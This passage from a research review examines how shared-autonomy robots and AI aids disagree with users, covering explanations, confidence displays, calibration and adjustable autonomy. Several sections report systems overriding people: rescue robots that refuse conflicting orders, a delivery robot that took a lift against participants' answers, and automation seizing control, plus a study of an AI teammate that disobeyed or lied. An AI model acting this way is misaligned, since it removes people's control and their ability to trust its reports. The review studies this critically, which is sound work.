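One group worked with the original silent robot. The second group's robot could tell them which way to turn by saying "Let's rotate the table clockwise", for example. The third group's robot could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task". All three robots were designed to give way to people who kept insisting. The talking robots did not speak straight away, so anyone who switched after the first disagreement never heard them.

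With the silent robot, 60% of people switched to the better position. This rose to 79% with the robot that claimed to know best and 100% with the one that gave instructions. Instructions worked significantly better than either silence (p < 0.001) or the claim (p = 0.003). The difference between the claim and silence was not significant, but it was close. If the groups were about equal in size, the p-value would have been around 0.04 before the researchers corrected for three comparisons.

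People also rated the statement "The robot is trustworthy" on a five-point scale. The researchers tested whether average ratings were equivalent, meaning less than half a point apart. The robot that gave instructions and the silent robot had equivalent ratings, but the test did not establish equivalence between the robot that claimed to know best and the silent robot. The researchers conclude that the claim failed to retain trust. That goes too far, because failing to show that two ratings are close does not show that they differ.

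The researchers suspected that "I think" had made the robot sound unsure, so they had 52 new people work with a robot that said "I know the best way of doing the task". Of these, 90% switched, which was not significantly more than the earlier 79%, and trust was about the same. People still doubted the robot, and one wrote that it "was wrong, which made me not trust it". But 90% is well above the 60% who switched with the silent robot. The researchers don't report that comparison, and the groups took part at different times, but a rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.001. Simply claiming to know best seems to make people switch, even when many of them don't believe the claim.

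The robot's software decides when speaking is worthwhile. It estimates the person's adaptability and also their compliance, c, which is the probability that they switch after the robot tells them to. The better position is worth 20 points and the other 15, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. A robot that gives way immediately gets 15. One that first uses a step to give an instruction gets 20 × 0.9 = 18 if the person complies, and 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 if they refuse and it then gives way. On this simplified calculation, the instruction is worthwhile if c is above one third. In the data collected to set up the model, most people complied immediately, so speaking would usually be worthwhile.

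### Why this does not show that reasons fail

The robot's statement "I think I know the best way of doing the task" asserts that it is competent but gives no reason for disagreeing, although Nikolaidis and colleagues describe it as telling people why the robot disagrees. Participants could not check the claim. One wrote that the robot "thinks that he knows better than me", and another wondered whether it was "programmed to oppose me".

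People who heard the instruction often supplied a reason for it themselves. Some guessed that the robot was harder to move than they were, or that it worked more efficiently when pushing. One guessed correctly that "it wanted to see the doorway". They seem to have assumed that the robot had some purpose in making a specific request, whereas its claim to know best gave people reason to compare its judgement with their own.

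The researchers suggest several reasons for the doubts. Participants couldn't verify the claim, and may have found it offensive to be told only that the robot knew best. The robot may also have lacked authority. In an experiment the researchers cite, people followed a robot labelled as an emergency guide during a simulated fire alarm, including people who had watched it navigate badly minutes before. Or the robot in the videos may not have looked human enough for people to credit it with expertise.

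A real reason should have worked better if the problem was that people couldn't check the claim, but it might have failed too if the problem was the robot's status or appearance. The researchers could have tested this by adding a robot that said it couldn't see the door with its forward camera. They suggest this for future work but warn that too much information could confuse people.

They also suggest letting people learn from the result. Someone who carries the table their own way and sees the robot fail to find the exit may choose differently next time. That would do little harm with a table, but it is a poor way to teach someone that a bottle is too heavy for the arm.

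### Following the robot or judging it

In the table-carrying task, the robot was always right, so 100% compliance was the best possible result. But the instruction didn't help people judge whether the robot was right, and they might have followed a mistaken robot just as readily.

An experiment that counts only how often people switch to the robot's choice can rank an explanation below an instruction, even when the explanation leads to better results. Suppose a robot disagrees with people's choices and is right 80% of the time. If everyone follows its instructions, the result is good 80% of the time. Suppose the robot instead gives a reason, which persuades 90% of people when the robot is right but only 30% when it is wrong. The result is then good 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86% of the time, although only 78% of people switch.

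The instruction does better than the explanation if the robot is rarely wrong. When the robot is right 95% of the time, the instruction gives a good result 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the explanation. With these numbers, the two do equally well when the robot is right 87.5% of the time. A designer who isn't sure how often the robot is right therefore has a reason to prefer explanations that people can reject.

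Some researchers want explanations to help people judge when to trust a robot. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, compared automatically generated explanations, on the premise that people will trust a robot more accurately if they understand how it makes decisions. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, add that human teammates may not understand even the best possible decision, which can lead to improper trust and then to disuse or misuse. By this standard, an explanation succeeds if it leads people to reject a robot that is wrong. Following the emergency robot after seeing it navigate badly would count as misuse, however many people complied.

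### Reasons that people can check

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested giving drivers a reason they could check by looking at the road, in *Why did my car just do that?* Sixty-four students drove a simulated car that braked by itself for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. Depending on the group, the car announced "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead" or "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", or made no announcement.

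Drivers who heard about the obstacle accepted the car more, with an average score of 24.3, apparently out of 40, compared with 21.4 for the others (p < 0.05). The score combined ratings of how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable the car was. It is an awkward measure of trust, because someone who resents a car for taking control might also call it dominant.

The reason had less effect on safety. Of six measures of safe driving, only the number of times people drifted over the edge of the road differed significantly. Drivers who heard only that the car was braking drifted 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 for those who also heard why. Hearing only "Obstacle ahead" made no difference compared with hearing nothing. The full message went with the safest driving but also left drivers feeling worst, possibly because it was too much to take in while driving.

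This is evidence that drivers can find automatic braking more acceptable when they are given a reason they can check. But the experiment did not measure compliance, since the car braked whatever the driver thought. The driver also presumably wanted to avoid the obstacle, so there was little to disagree about.

*I know this looks bad, but I can explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 156 people responded to scenarios where an AI teammate explained its actions. Explanations increased trust when the AI had disobeyed orders but reduced it when the AI had lied. This suggests that an explanation can help after disobedience, at least when people are judging a scenario, and that people respond to what the explanation reveals rather than simply rewarding the AI for explaining itself.

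### Explaining and asking permission

A more recent experiment found no benefit from explanations when a robot came too close. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) had 20 people sit inside a line taped about a metre from them, and told them that no robot should cross it. While each person worked on a puzzle, an experimenter secretly controlled a humanoid robot that approached to scan their progress, which meant crossing the line.

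Each participant experienced four versions of the robot. Two asked permission to cross, and two crossed without asking. One version of each kind also explained that it needed information for its next task and had to come closer to collect it. Participants then answered questions about how comfortable, predictable and trustworthy they found the robot.

People trusted the robot significantly more when it asked (p < 0.001), but the explanation had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.49). The trust score even included a question about whether the explanation was helpful, which should have favoured the robots that gave one. With only 20 people, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

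The timing was also unfavourable, because the robot that crossed without asking explained itself only after it had crossed. One participant said that the robot should explain beforehand "or not at all", and another said the reason reduced their discomfort but didn't make the behaviour acceptable. Timing can't account for everything, because the robot that asked permission gave its reason first, and people trusted it about as much as the one that asked without giving a reason. Perhaps asking had already removed most of the concern, or the reason was too obvious to add anything. Two participants said the task was simple enough to need no explanation.

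Research on automated cars at the University of Michigan also suggests that timing matters. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, told the business magazine DBusiness that explanations promote trust only if the car gives them before it acts. A robot arm would therefore need to explain that the left bottle is too heavy before it takes the other one, while the person can still respond.

### Polite requests and commands

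"Let's rotate the table clockwise", which Nikolaidis and colleagues call a command, sounds more like a suggestion. Blunter orders have done worse in studies where the robot and the person have different goals.

In *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021) report two online studies of cleaning robots that needed someone to move. In one, 61 people imagined putting luggage into a train station locker, and in the other, 93 imagined preparing for a party in their own kitchen. Each person saw five of 15 ways the robot might behave, then said whether they would move and how acceptable and trustworthy they found the robot.

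The robot might ask "Would you please clear the way for me?", give a reason such as "I have to clean here", or order the person to "Step aside!" It might also make the same demand three times, move uncomfortably close, or threaten to call security or, in the kitchen, to go on strike.

People found the commands, threats and other negative behaviours less acceptable and less trustworthy than polite or neutral ones. They were also less effective than the polite ones at getting people to say they would move. In the kitchen study, nine people wrote that they would respond to negative behaviour by switching the robot off. This is one of the few signs that a robot's manner could lead to disuse, although these people were only predicting what they would do.

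Neutral behaviours, which included giving a reason, were about as acceptable and trustworthy as polite ones. The effect of a reason is hard to isolate, because only about 20 people rated each behaviour in the station study and 32 in the kitchen study, and most of the tests combined several behaviours. The station study also suggests that compliance does not reliably indicate approval. People who felt the robot had more power in the situation were significantly more likely to say they would move, but people who found its behaviour more acceptable were not.

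In a larger study, *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) showed 335 people videos in which they and a delivery robot both needed a small lift. The robot said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!" In both cases it added that it had to deliver food before the food got cold. Because the robot always gave the same reason, the study tests the effect of politeness but not of explaining.

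People accepted and trusted the polite robot more. The researchers found no significant difference in whether people intended to let the robot go first, but they split the data into three comparisons, and the polite request did better in all three. The combined rates are about 71% for the polite request and 57% for the command, and a rough calculation suggests this difference is significant (p of about 0.01). Politeness probably helps with compliance as well as trust.

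The robot also overrode some participants. They had read that it would give people priority and said they would take the lift first, but the robot took it anyway. Their acceptance of the robot averaged −1.20 if it had asked politely and −1.24 if it had given an order. Among people who had agreed to wait for the same robot, acceptance averaged 0.42 after a polite request and 0.01 after an order. Those who refused may have liked the robot less from the start, which could explain part of the gap. But neither courtesy nor a sensible reason made the robot acceptable to people whose answer it had ignored. Only about 20 to 25 of them received each kind of request, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from politeness.

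## Does it help to show what the system believes and how sure it is?

People steer a robot better when they can see which goal it has inferred, though seeing this only sometimes raises their trust. When the robot disagrees with them, they also need to know how sure it is that an option other than the one they chose is better, but researchers have rarely tested showing this in shared autonomy. Experiments with other systems suggest that people rely more on a system that reports high confidence, even when the confidence is unjustified.

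### Has it misunderstood, or does it disagree?

Someone who pushes the joystick left and sees the arm go right can't tell why. The system may have wrongly inferred that they want the right-hand bottle, or it may have correctly inferred that they want the left-hand one but rated the other as better.

If the system has misread the goal, the person should push left more clearly, because each push raises the system's estimate that the left bottle is the goal. If the system has read the goal correctly but rates the other bottle as better, more pushing adds no information about the goal, although a guiding robot would raise its estimate of how stubborn the person is. The person then needs to decide whether the system's rating is right. Someone who mistakes this disagreement for a misreading may fight an arm that is about to prevent a spill. The opposite mistake is to give way to an arm that has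 not assessed which bottle is better.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes two problems that arise when people have to guess the inferred goal from the arm's motion. They keep steering after the robot has understood them, and they don't notice a misread goal until the arm is well off course. The paper proposes that the robot choose movements that both approach the inferred goal and make that goal obvious. The person would then see sooner that the arm was heading for the right-hand bottle, but still wouldn't know why.

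### Showing the inferred goal

Belsare and colleagues compared four ways of showing people what the robot had inferred. Twenty-five people used a game controller to steer a robot arm through two tasks. In the simpler task, they put drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom. In the more cluttered task, they picked three of six objects in a set order and put each in the correct recycling bin.

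The same software inferred the goal and blended the commands throughout, so only the display differed. The sparse visual display drew a box around the object the robot thought the person wanted. The rich one drew a box around every candidate, with a label and a confidence score. The sparse spoken version named the new object whenever the robot's guess changed, and the rich one read out the confidence for every candidate that scored above 40%. Participants also did each task with a silent robot and with no assistance.

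With each of the four displays, the robot's guess matched the assigned goal for a larger share of the time than with the silent robot (p < 0.05 in both tasks). The guess also changed fewer times (p < 0.01), which was the study's measure of corrective input. This measure is indirect but reasonable, because the guess depended on how people moved the joystick. The four displays did not differ significantly from one another on either measure.

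The effect on trust was less consistent. In the sorting task, average trust on a seven-point scale rose from 4.56 with the silent robot to 5.52 with the sparse visual display (p = 0.033, corrected for multiple comparisons). No other display raised trust significantly in that task, and no display did in the shelving task. When asked directly at the end, people said they trusted the robot more with visual than with spoken feedback (p = 0.001).

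People's preferences depended on the task. For shelving, 52% chose the rich visual display and 24% the sparse one, but for sorting, 16% chose the rich one and 48% the sparse one. Hardly anyone chose the rich spoken version, which one participant called "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all".

### Why more probabilities did not bring more trust

The researchers think the extra information overwhelmed people when the scene was already crowded. One participant liked the confidence scores while shelving but "did not even look at the labels or the numbers" while sorting. Spoken probabilities were worse because people had to listen to them while steering and couldn't ignore them and return to them later.

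Overload doesn't explain why most people preferred the rich visual display in the shelving task. The researchers suggest that this display strengthened trust, but their ratings don't support this. Average trust rose most with the sparse visual display in that task too, and even that increase was not significant, so people can evidently like seeing the numbers without trusting the robot more.

A simpler explanation is that people had little use for the numbers. They already knew which object they wanted, so they could carry on unless the box was around the wrong one, whether the robot was 60% or 90% sure. Numbers that keep changing also reveal that the robot is unsure, which isn't reassuring. With 25 participants, though, the study can't establish that people trust the sparse display more than the rich one. It shows only that one of them did significantly better than no display in one task.

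Percentages may be more useful for telling people when they can stop steering. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, displayed the probability the robot gave to each goal. Twenty-five people online watched the start of an animated arm's movement and chose whether to correct it, and ten others steered a real arm. Both groups gave less input when they could see the percentages (p < 0.005). The result for the real arm is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the test seems to have treated each person's three trials as if they came from different people. Neither group was shown the robot's top guess alone, which might have reduced input just as much.

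The researchers then changed how the robot interpreted the joystick, reasoning that a push means something different when the person can see the display. If the display already shows their goal at 80%, they have little reason to push, so a push suggests that the robot is wrong. Suppose the robot gives one object a probability of 80% and another 20%, and the person pushes in a direction that suits both equally. The old rule leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the new one, with the simplest settings, gives 0.8 × e^(−0.8) = 0.36 and 0.2 × e^(−0.2) = 0.16. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these put the first object at 69%. When the person lets go, the robot gradually increases its share of control.

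Twelve people used this version for three kitchen tasks and gave significantly less input in each (p < 0.001). But the robot responds the same way to someone who has given up arguing as to someone who agrees, and Hoegerman and colleagues did not measure trust.

A display of probabilities can also mislead someone whose goal isn't on the robot's list, like the person in the first section reaching for the glass between two bottles. The robot in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) separately estimates how well any goal it knows explains the person's input, and can ask for a demonstration if none does. Telling this person "I don't recognise what you are doing" would be more useful than showing them the percentages.

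### How sure is it that the other option is better?

In both studies, the researchers assigned the goals, and the robot never preferred a different one. A score of 90% meant that the robot was fairly sure what the person wanted, but the score didn't measure whether the person should want it.

Suppose instead that the display shows that the system has identified the left bottle as the one the person wants, but is 90% sure that the right one is better. If the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy, the right bottle will be better in nine out of ten such cases.

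Whether the person should switch also depends on how good their own judgement is. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) criticises many confidence displays for ignoring this. Suppose that each bottle is equally likely to be better, that the person picks the better one 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the person picks the left-hand bottle and the system is 90% sure that the right-hand one is better, the system's judgement gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the right-hand bottle, and the person's gives odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying these gives 27 to 7, or a 79% chance that the right-hand bottle is better, so the person should switch.

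If the system reports a well-calibrated 55%, its odds for the right bottle are 11 to 9. Multiplying these by the person's own odds of 3 to 7 gives 33 to 63. The right bottle now has only a 34% chance of being better, so the person should insist on the left one. Someone with no idea which bottle was better should in theory follow the system even at 55%, but in every 100 disagreements this would get them the better bottle only ten more times than insisting on the left one. Almost any other reason for wanting the left bottle would outweigh that.

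### Do people defer at the right times?

An experiment with a simulated vehicle comes closest to testing this in shared control. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had 155 people guide a robot across a grid containing craters. They could switch at any time between driving it themselves and letting it drive. In some rounds, the robot first reported how confident it was of reaching the goal, on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants got reports based on 100 simulated runs of the route, while others got random reports.

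People had significantly fewer failures with the informed reports than with no report (p < 0.0001), though they also abandoned more missions. They let the robot drive more when it reported high confidence. But they tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, so the informed reports seem to have helped because they were accurate, not because people could judge their accuracy.

The informed reports did not significantly increase trust in the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or reliability (p = 0.25). People can therefore rely on a robot more appropriately without trusting it much more overall. The robot reported on its own driving, not on a choice the person had made, so this is still not evidence about an arm that classifies someone's choice of bottle as a mistake.

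Decision aids are closer in that respect, because they can contradict an answer the person has already given. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After answering, participants could keep their own prediction or use an AI's. Half of them also saw accurate figures for how often the AI was right in similar cases.

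When people could see the AI's confidence, they chose the AI much more often if its confidence was above 80%. Otherwise, they chose it about equally often however sure it was. Seeing the confidence led them to defer at the right times, but their final answers were no more accurate, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. People were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so relying on their own judgement didn't help even when the AI correctly reported low confidence, such as 55%.

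In the bottle example, the person gained from insisting at 55% because they were right 70% of the time and made different mistakes from the system. A person who knows that their medicine is in the left bottle may have the same kind of advantage. Zhang and colleagues gave some participants a fact that the AI lacked. This made no clear difference, but each version of the experiment had only nine participants.

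In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were less likely to adopt conflicting AI advice when they were more confident in their own answer, with the odds falling by about 42% for each extra point of confidence. That makes sense only if more confident people are more often right. Participants had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but they were right about half the time after seeing its predictions, so many of them must have rejected good advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer in a question-answering task.

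### When the figures are overconfident

Now suppose that when the display shows 90%, the right-hand bottle is better only 60% of the time. Combined with the person's own judgement, that gives odds of 9 to 14, or a 39% chance, that the right-hand bottle is better. The person should insist on the left-hand bottle. If they believe the display, they will switch and get the worse bottle in 61 out of 100 disagreements instead of 39.

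Overconfidence does harm when an inflated figure persuades people to give up a judgement that was better than the system's. Not all overconfidence does this. If the true figure were 80%, the person should still switch, because the system would still be right more often than they are. If the display said 55% and the true figure was 50%, they should insist on their own choice either way.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this by asking 252 people to identify the city in a photograph. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%. Half the participants first learned whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and practised with feedback on their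 answers.

The table gives the share of tasks in which people changed their answer to the AI's. When the AI was right, the shares are low partly because many people already had the correct answer.

| AI's average confidence | Told about calibration? | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 17% | 30% | 6.5 |
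| 70% | No | 27% | 28% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 27% | 41% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 20% | 32% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 27% | 29% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 20% | 32% | 8.0 |

Without the extra information, overconfidence made people accept more of the AI's wrong answers but no more of its correct ones. Underconfidence made them miss correct answers. Only about a quarter of the people with the overconfident AI noticed the problem. The group's trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of people with the calibrated AI, so trust questionnaires alone would not have revealed the problem.

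Telling people about the AI's overconfidence reduced misuse but increased disuse. About three-quarters now recognised the overconfidence, and they accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more correct ones and were no more accurate overall. They had lost trust in the AI's predictions as well as its confidence scores, though the predictions were as good as before.

However, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a study in which making an AI look more confident than it should be improved people's final decisions. This could happen if people would otherwise dismiss too much good advice. A designer would need to know that they were doing so before inflating the AI's confidence, and the inflated figure could still mislead someone whose judgement was better than average.

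People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw only an AI's stated confidence, judged whether the AI was right, and were told the answer after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about as high as with a well-calibrated one. But when the AI was right more often at low confidence than at high confidence, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

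The user of a robot arm would rarely get such clear feedback, because a useful override can look just like a pointless one. If the person insists and the left bottle arrives safely, they still can't conclude that the 90% was too high, because even a well-calibrated system is wrong one time in ten when it is 90% sure.

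## Who should set how much the system does on its own?

People are more willing to use an imperfect system if they can adjust what it does, and even a small adjustment seems to be enough. But this finding comes from studies of forecasting, and it is unclear what would count as a small adjustment when a robot arm moves toward a different bottle from the one the person wants. Experiments with robots that change their own level of autonomy have been small, and few have tested what happens when the person's choice is the worse one.

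In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers fixed the robot's share of control, or the rule for calculating it. With adjustable autonomy, the user, the system, or both can change that setting during use. If the user sets the level, they might turn the arm's help down, and the arm has to stay at that level even when it estimates with high confidence that the left bottle is too heavy. If the system sets the level, it takes more control when it calculates that the user needs help, and the user can resist only through a joystick whose input the software may ignore. If both can change the level, either can take over, so the designer needs a rule for when both try to do so at once.

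### When the user sets the level

Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, had 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, tune how a robot arm helped them. The arm blended the person's commands with its own, and three numbers determined its share: the confidence at which it started to help, the confidence at which its share stopped rising, and the maximum share. Users said "more" or "a little less", and an operator changed the numbers between attempts.

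For example, suppose the arm starts helping at a confidence of 0.3 and reaches its maximum share of 0.8 at a confidence of 0.7. At 0.5, halfway between the two, its share is 0.4. If the user asks for more help, the operator lowers both confidence levels by 0.1 and raises the maximum share by 0.1. The arm's share at a confidence of 0.5 is then about 0.68.

The maximum matters most when the user and the system disagree. In the first section's example, a user who set the maximum at 0.5 would stop the arm from moving right while they pushed left, however high the system's confidence was. But they still wouldn't get the left bottle easily, because the arm would drift forward between the two bottles.

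Participants first tried the arm with no help and at three preset levels of help. They spent about ten minutes tuning the help for each of two tasks, reaching for an object to grasp and reaching into a bowl to scoop. In 7 of the 34 rounds of tuning, the chosen setting was slower than the maximum preset by at least one standard error. The researchers conclude that people were not simply trying to save time or effort. The times are weak evidence for this, because participants made only three attempts at each setting. If the two settings were equally fast, chance would produce roughly five to eight such rounds.

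The changes people made before the second task are more informative. Uninjured participants reduced the arm's help (p = 0.006) and then performed worse, while those with spinal cord injuries increased it (p = 0.020) and then performed better. Only four participants were injured, so this difference needs confirming. If it holds, experiments on uninjured volunteers will lead researchers to overestimate how much help the intended users would give up to stay in control.

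Whether the uninjured participants chose too little help depends on what they wanted. Someone who enjoys steering may happily take a few seconds longer. Choosing less help would be a mistake only if they misjudged how useful the help was, and these participants had already tried the maximum. A new user at home might turn the help down after one bad experience and never learn how useful it is. People can also be slow to turn it back up. In a 2012 study by Desai and colleagues, described in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), operators took longer to return to a robot's autonomous mode after its reliability recovered than they had taken to leave it.

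*SARI* (2022) reports that disabled adults who operate assistive robots preferred shared autonomy to both full autonomy and full manual control. It cites two studies for this, but Gopinath and colleagues, who ran one of them, don't report asking participants to compare shared control with a fully autonomous arm. They also didn't measure trust, and their arm never favoured an object other than the one the person wanted.

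### How much control is enough?

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know to be imperfect, even when it outperforms them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could change its answers.

In their first experiment, 288 people forecast how 20 school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. They learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. Two other groups faced the same choice, but could adjust the model's forecasts if they chose them. One of these groups could move each forecast by up to 10 points, and the other could change 10 of the 20 by any amount. A fourth group saw the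 model's forecasts and could use them however they liked.

People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its forecasts, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. In a second experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result rather than as much as possible. In a third experiment, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied, had a higher opinion of the model and were more likely to choose it again. People who could make only limited adjustments were about as satisfied as those who could make unlimited ones, and they made better forecasts after feedback.

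A small limit on adjustments also protects accuracy. If people can change each forecast by at most 10 points, the worst possible adjustments would raise the model's average error from 17.5 points to 27.5.

The effect may have little to do with machines, since people in a supplementary experiment also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. People are also not always averse to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, note that people widely rely on algorithmic advice, from route planners to film recommendations. In an earlier experiment by Dietvorst's team, most people chose the algorithm if they had not seen it make mistakes. Being able to adjust a system may therefore matter most once users know that it can fail.

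Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Again, significantly more people chose the model when they could adjust its predictions. Showing them how the model worked had a smaller, non-significant effect. But people could make more than slight adjustments, moving each prediction by 50 bicycles when rentals averaged 190 an hour and the model's average error was 80.

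A forecast that someone has adjusted by 10 points is still mostly the model's forecast. The choice between two bottles can't be adjusted by degrees, because the arm goes to one or the other. A designer could let people make small changes to the arm's speed, path or grip, but people who want the left bottle may not accept being overridden just because they can slow the arm down. Forecasters also chose whether to use the model before they started, which is more like deciding whether to switch the arm on than trying to redirect it halfway to a bottle.

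Letting people set up the system beforehand might reduce such arguments. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which forecasters who could choose the model and its settings were more satisfied and made fewer adjustments afterwards. They were often good at avoiding the worst model, though they didn't always choose the best one.

### When the system sets the level

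Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, built robots that set their own level of autonomy and tried to keep people's trust high enough that they would accept it. In their simulated rescue, a person and two robots search buildings after an earthquake. The person can ask a robot what it is doing or send it to a building. Only the robots can detect a gas leak that will cause an explosion if nobody stops it, so they sometimes have good reason to disobey.

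The researchers defined a robot's autonomy as the probability that it sticks to its own plan when given a conflicting instruction. At an autonomy of 0.9, the robot obeys one conflicting instruction in ten. When it refuses, it says that it has to prioritise another building.

The robots estimated trust only from the timing and type of messages. Participants first practised with one robot set at 0.9 and another at 0.1, then rated their trust in each. The software used these ratings to learn how each person's messages varied with trust, and updated its estimate of trust during the task by Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sends two messages a minute when their trust is low and one every two minutes when it is high, and that the two are equally likely at the start. The probability of high trust then rises from 50% to 82% if the first minute passes without messages, and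 falls to 22% if the person sends two.

This method needs no questionnaires during the task, but silence is ambiguous. A person may stop sending messages because they trust the robot, are busy treating a victim, or no longer expect it to obey.

While the person's trust was stable, the robots matched their autonomy to it. When trust was low, at the start or after a decision that upset the person, they tried to repair it by explaining their decisions, asking for confirmation or reporting how likely a danger was, rather than just becoming more obedient.

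Sixteen students tried the trust-preserving robots and a version whose autonomy stayed fixed at a level based on the trust they had reported after practising. With the trust-preserving robots, they avoided an explosion in almost every trial, significantly more often than with the fixed version (p < 0.001), and sent fewer commands (p < 0.05). They also rated these robots as more helpful and trusted them more (p < 0.001). Successful rescues took about as long with either version. All 16 said they would choose the trust-preserving robots in future, but two said people should still have a manual override or a way to stop using the robots.

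This is some of the best evidence that people can accept a robot that disobeys them. However, the two versions differed in how they set their autonomy and how they communicated, so we can't tell from the study which difference mattered. People had little trust in the robots at first, so the comparison robots may often have obeyed people who didn't know about the gas. An obedient robot that told them about the leak might have done as well. The robots were also right about the danger. If they had been wrong, messages that restored trust would have encouraged misuse.

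A system that adjusts its autonomy to how well someone performs can also misjudge that performance. Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, designed a sliding level of autonomy for large tree-harvesting machines. Their software assesses operators partly by how far their actions depart from those of a near-optimal model, and it is meant to cope with erratic or uncooperative ones. But an expert who steers around soft ground that isn't in the model would also seem erratic, and the system might then take control from the person who knows better.

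### When both can change it

In mixed-initiative control, either the person or the robot can change the level of autonomy at any moment. Chiou and colleagues compared this with a design in which only the operator could change it. Twenty people, ten per design, each guided a simulated robot through a disaster site five times. They could drive it with a joypad or click on a destination and let it drive itself. The mixed-initiative software compared the robot's motion with a planner's prediction for good conditions and switched modes based on the difference.

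Average trust was 4.71 out of 5 with mixed initiative and 4.39 when only the operator could switch, a difference that was not significant. With groups this small, the difference would have needed to be about half a point to be significant. Between the first and last trials, trust rose from 4.6 to 4.9 with mixed initiative, which was significant (p = 0.034), and from 4.35 to 4.55 in the other group, which was not. These increases are so similar that they give little reason to think mixed initiative builds trust faster.

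These ratings are still high for a robot that could take the controls away, and the rating for one of the two trust statements was almost the same as in the table-clearing experiment. A likely reason is that the robot took over the driving but kept to the destination the operator chose.

Switching can add work and leave people unsure who is in control. To prevent this, the researchers trained everyone for 20 to 25 minutes and marked each switch with an alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice. In the mixed-initiative group, operators who felt that they and the robot understood each other tended to make fewer switches (a correlation of −0.66) and finish faster (−0.72). When only the operator could switch, those with less confidence in themselves tended to report a higher workload (−0.79). The mixed-initiative group showed no significant correlation between self-confidence and workload,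 so sole responsibility for switching may burden people who are unsure of themselves. Each correlation is based on ten people.

### Feeling the disagreement through a steering wheel

Unlike a joystick, a motorised steering wheel can let people feel when the system's choice differs from theirs. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared two ways of sharing such a wheel. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn it together, so the driver feels any conflict as a force and can push back. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. Here, the driver took over by turning the wheel with more than a very light force, and the automation gradually resumed steering after the driver's force had stayed below that level for a second.

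Twenty-four people each drove a simulated car eight times with the automation, four times in each mode. On every drive, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. With haptic shared control, drivers reacted sooner (p < 0.001), used less peak force (p < 0.001) and kept a longer time to collision (p = 0.03) than in the other mode. They also gave higher ratings for trust, safety and having enough control, but the researchers treat those comparisons as exploratory.

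The result favours continuous sharing over sudden handovers, partly because of how the researchers built the two modes. They included no warnings in traded control, and four drivers described the effort of readjusting after abrupt takeovers. The researchers also used different signals to time reactions in the two modes, so some of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement.

Drivers' sense of control was also a poor guide to how much control they had. Those who reacted later to the automation's error tended to say they had more control (p = 0.014), perhaps because a late correction must be larger and so feels more like steering. A system that used such ratings to set its autonomy could get the level badly wrong.

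In this experiment, the driver was right whenever it mattered, so an easy takeover could only help. But the same light turn of the wheel would also cancel the automation's correct emergency manoeuvre. George and colleagues leave cases where the automation outperforms the driver to future research.

### What a veto costs

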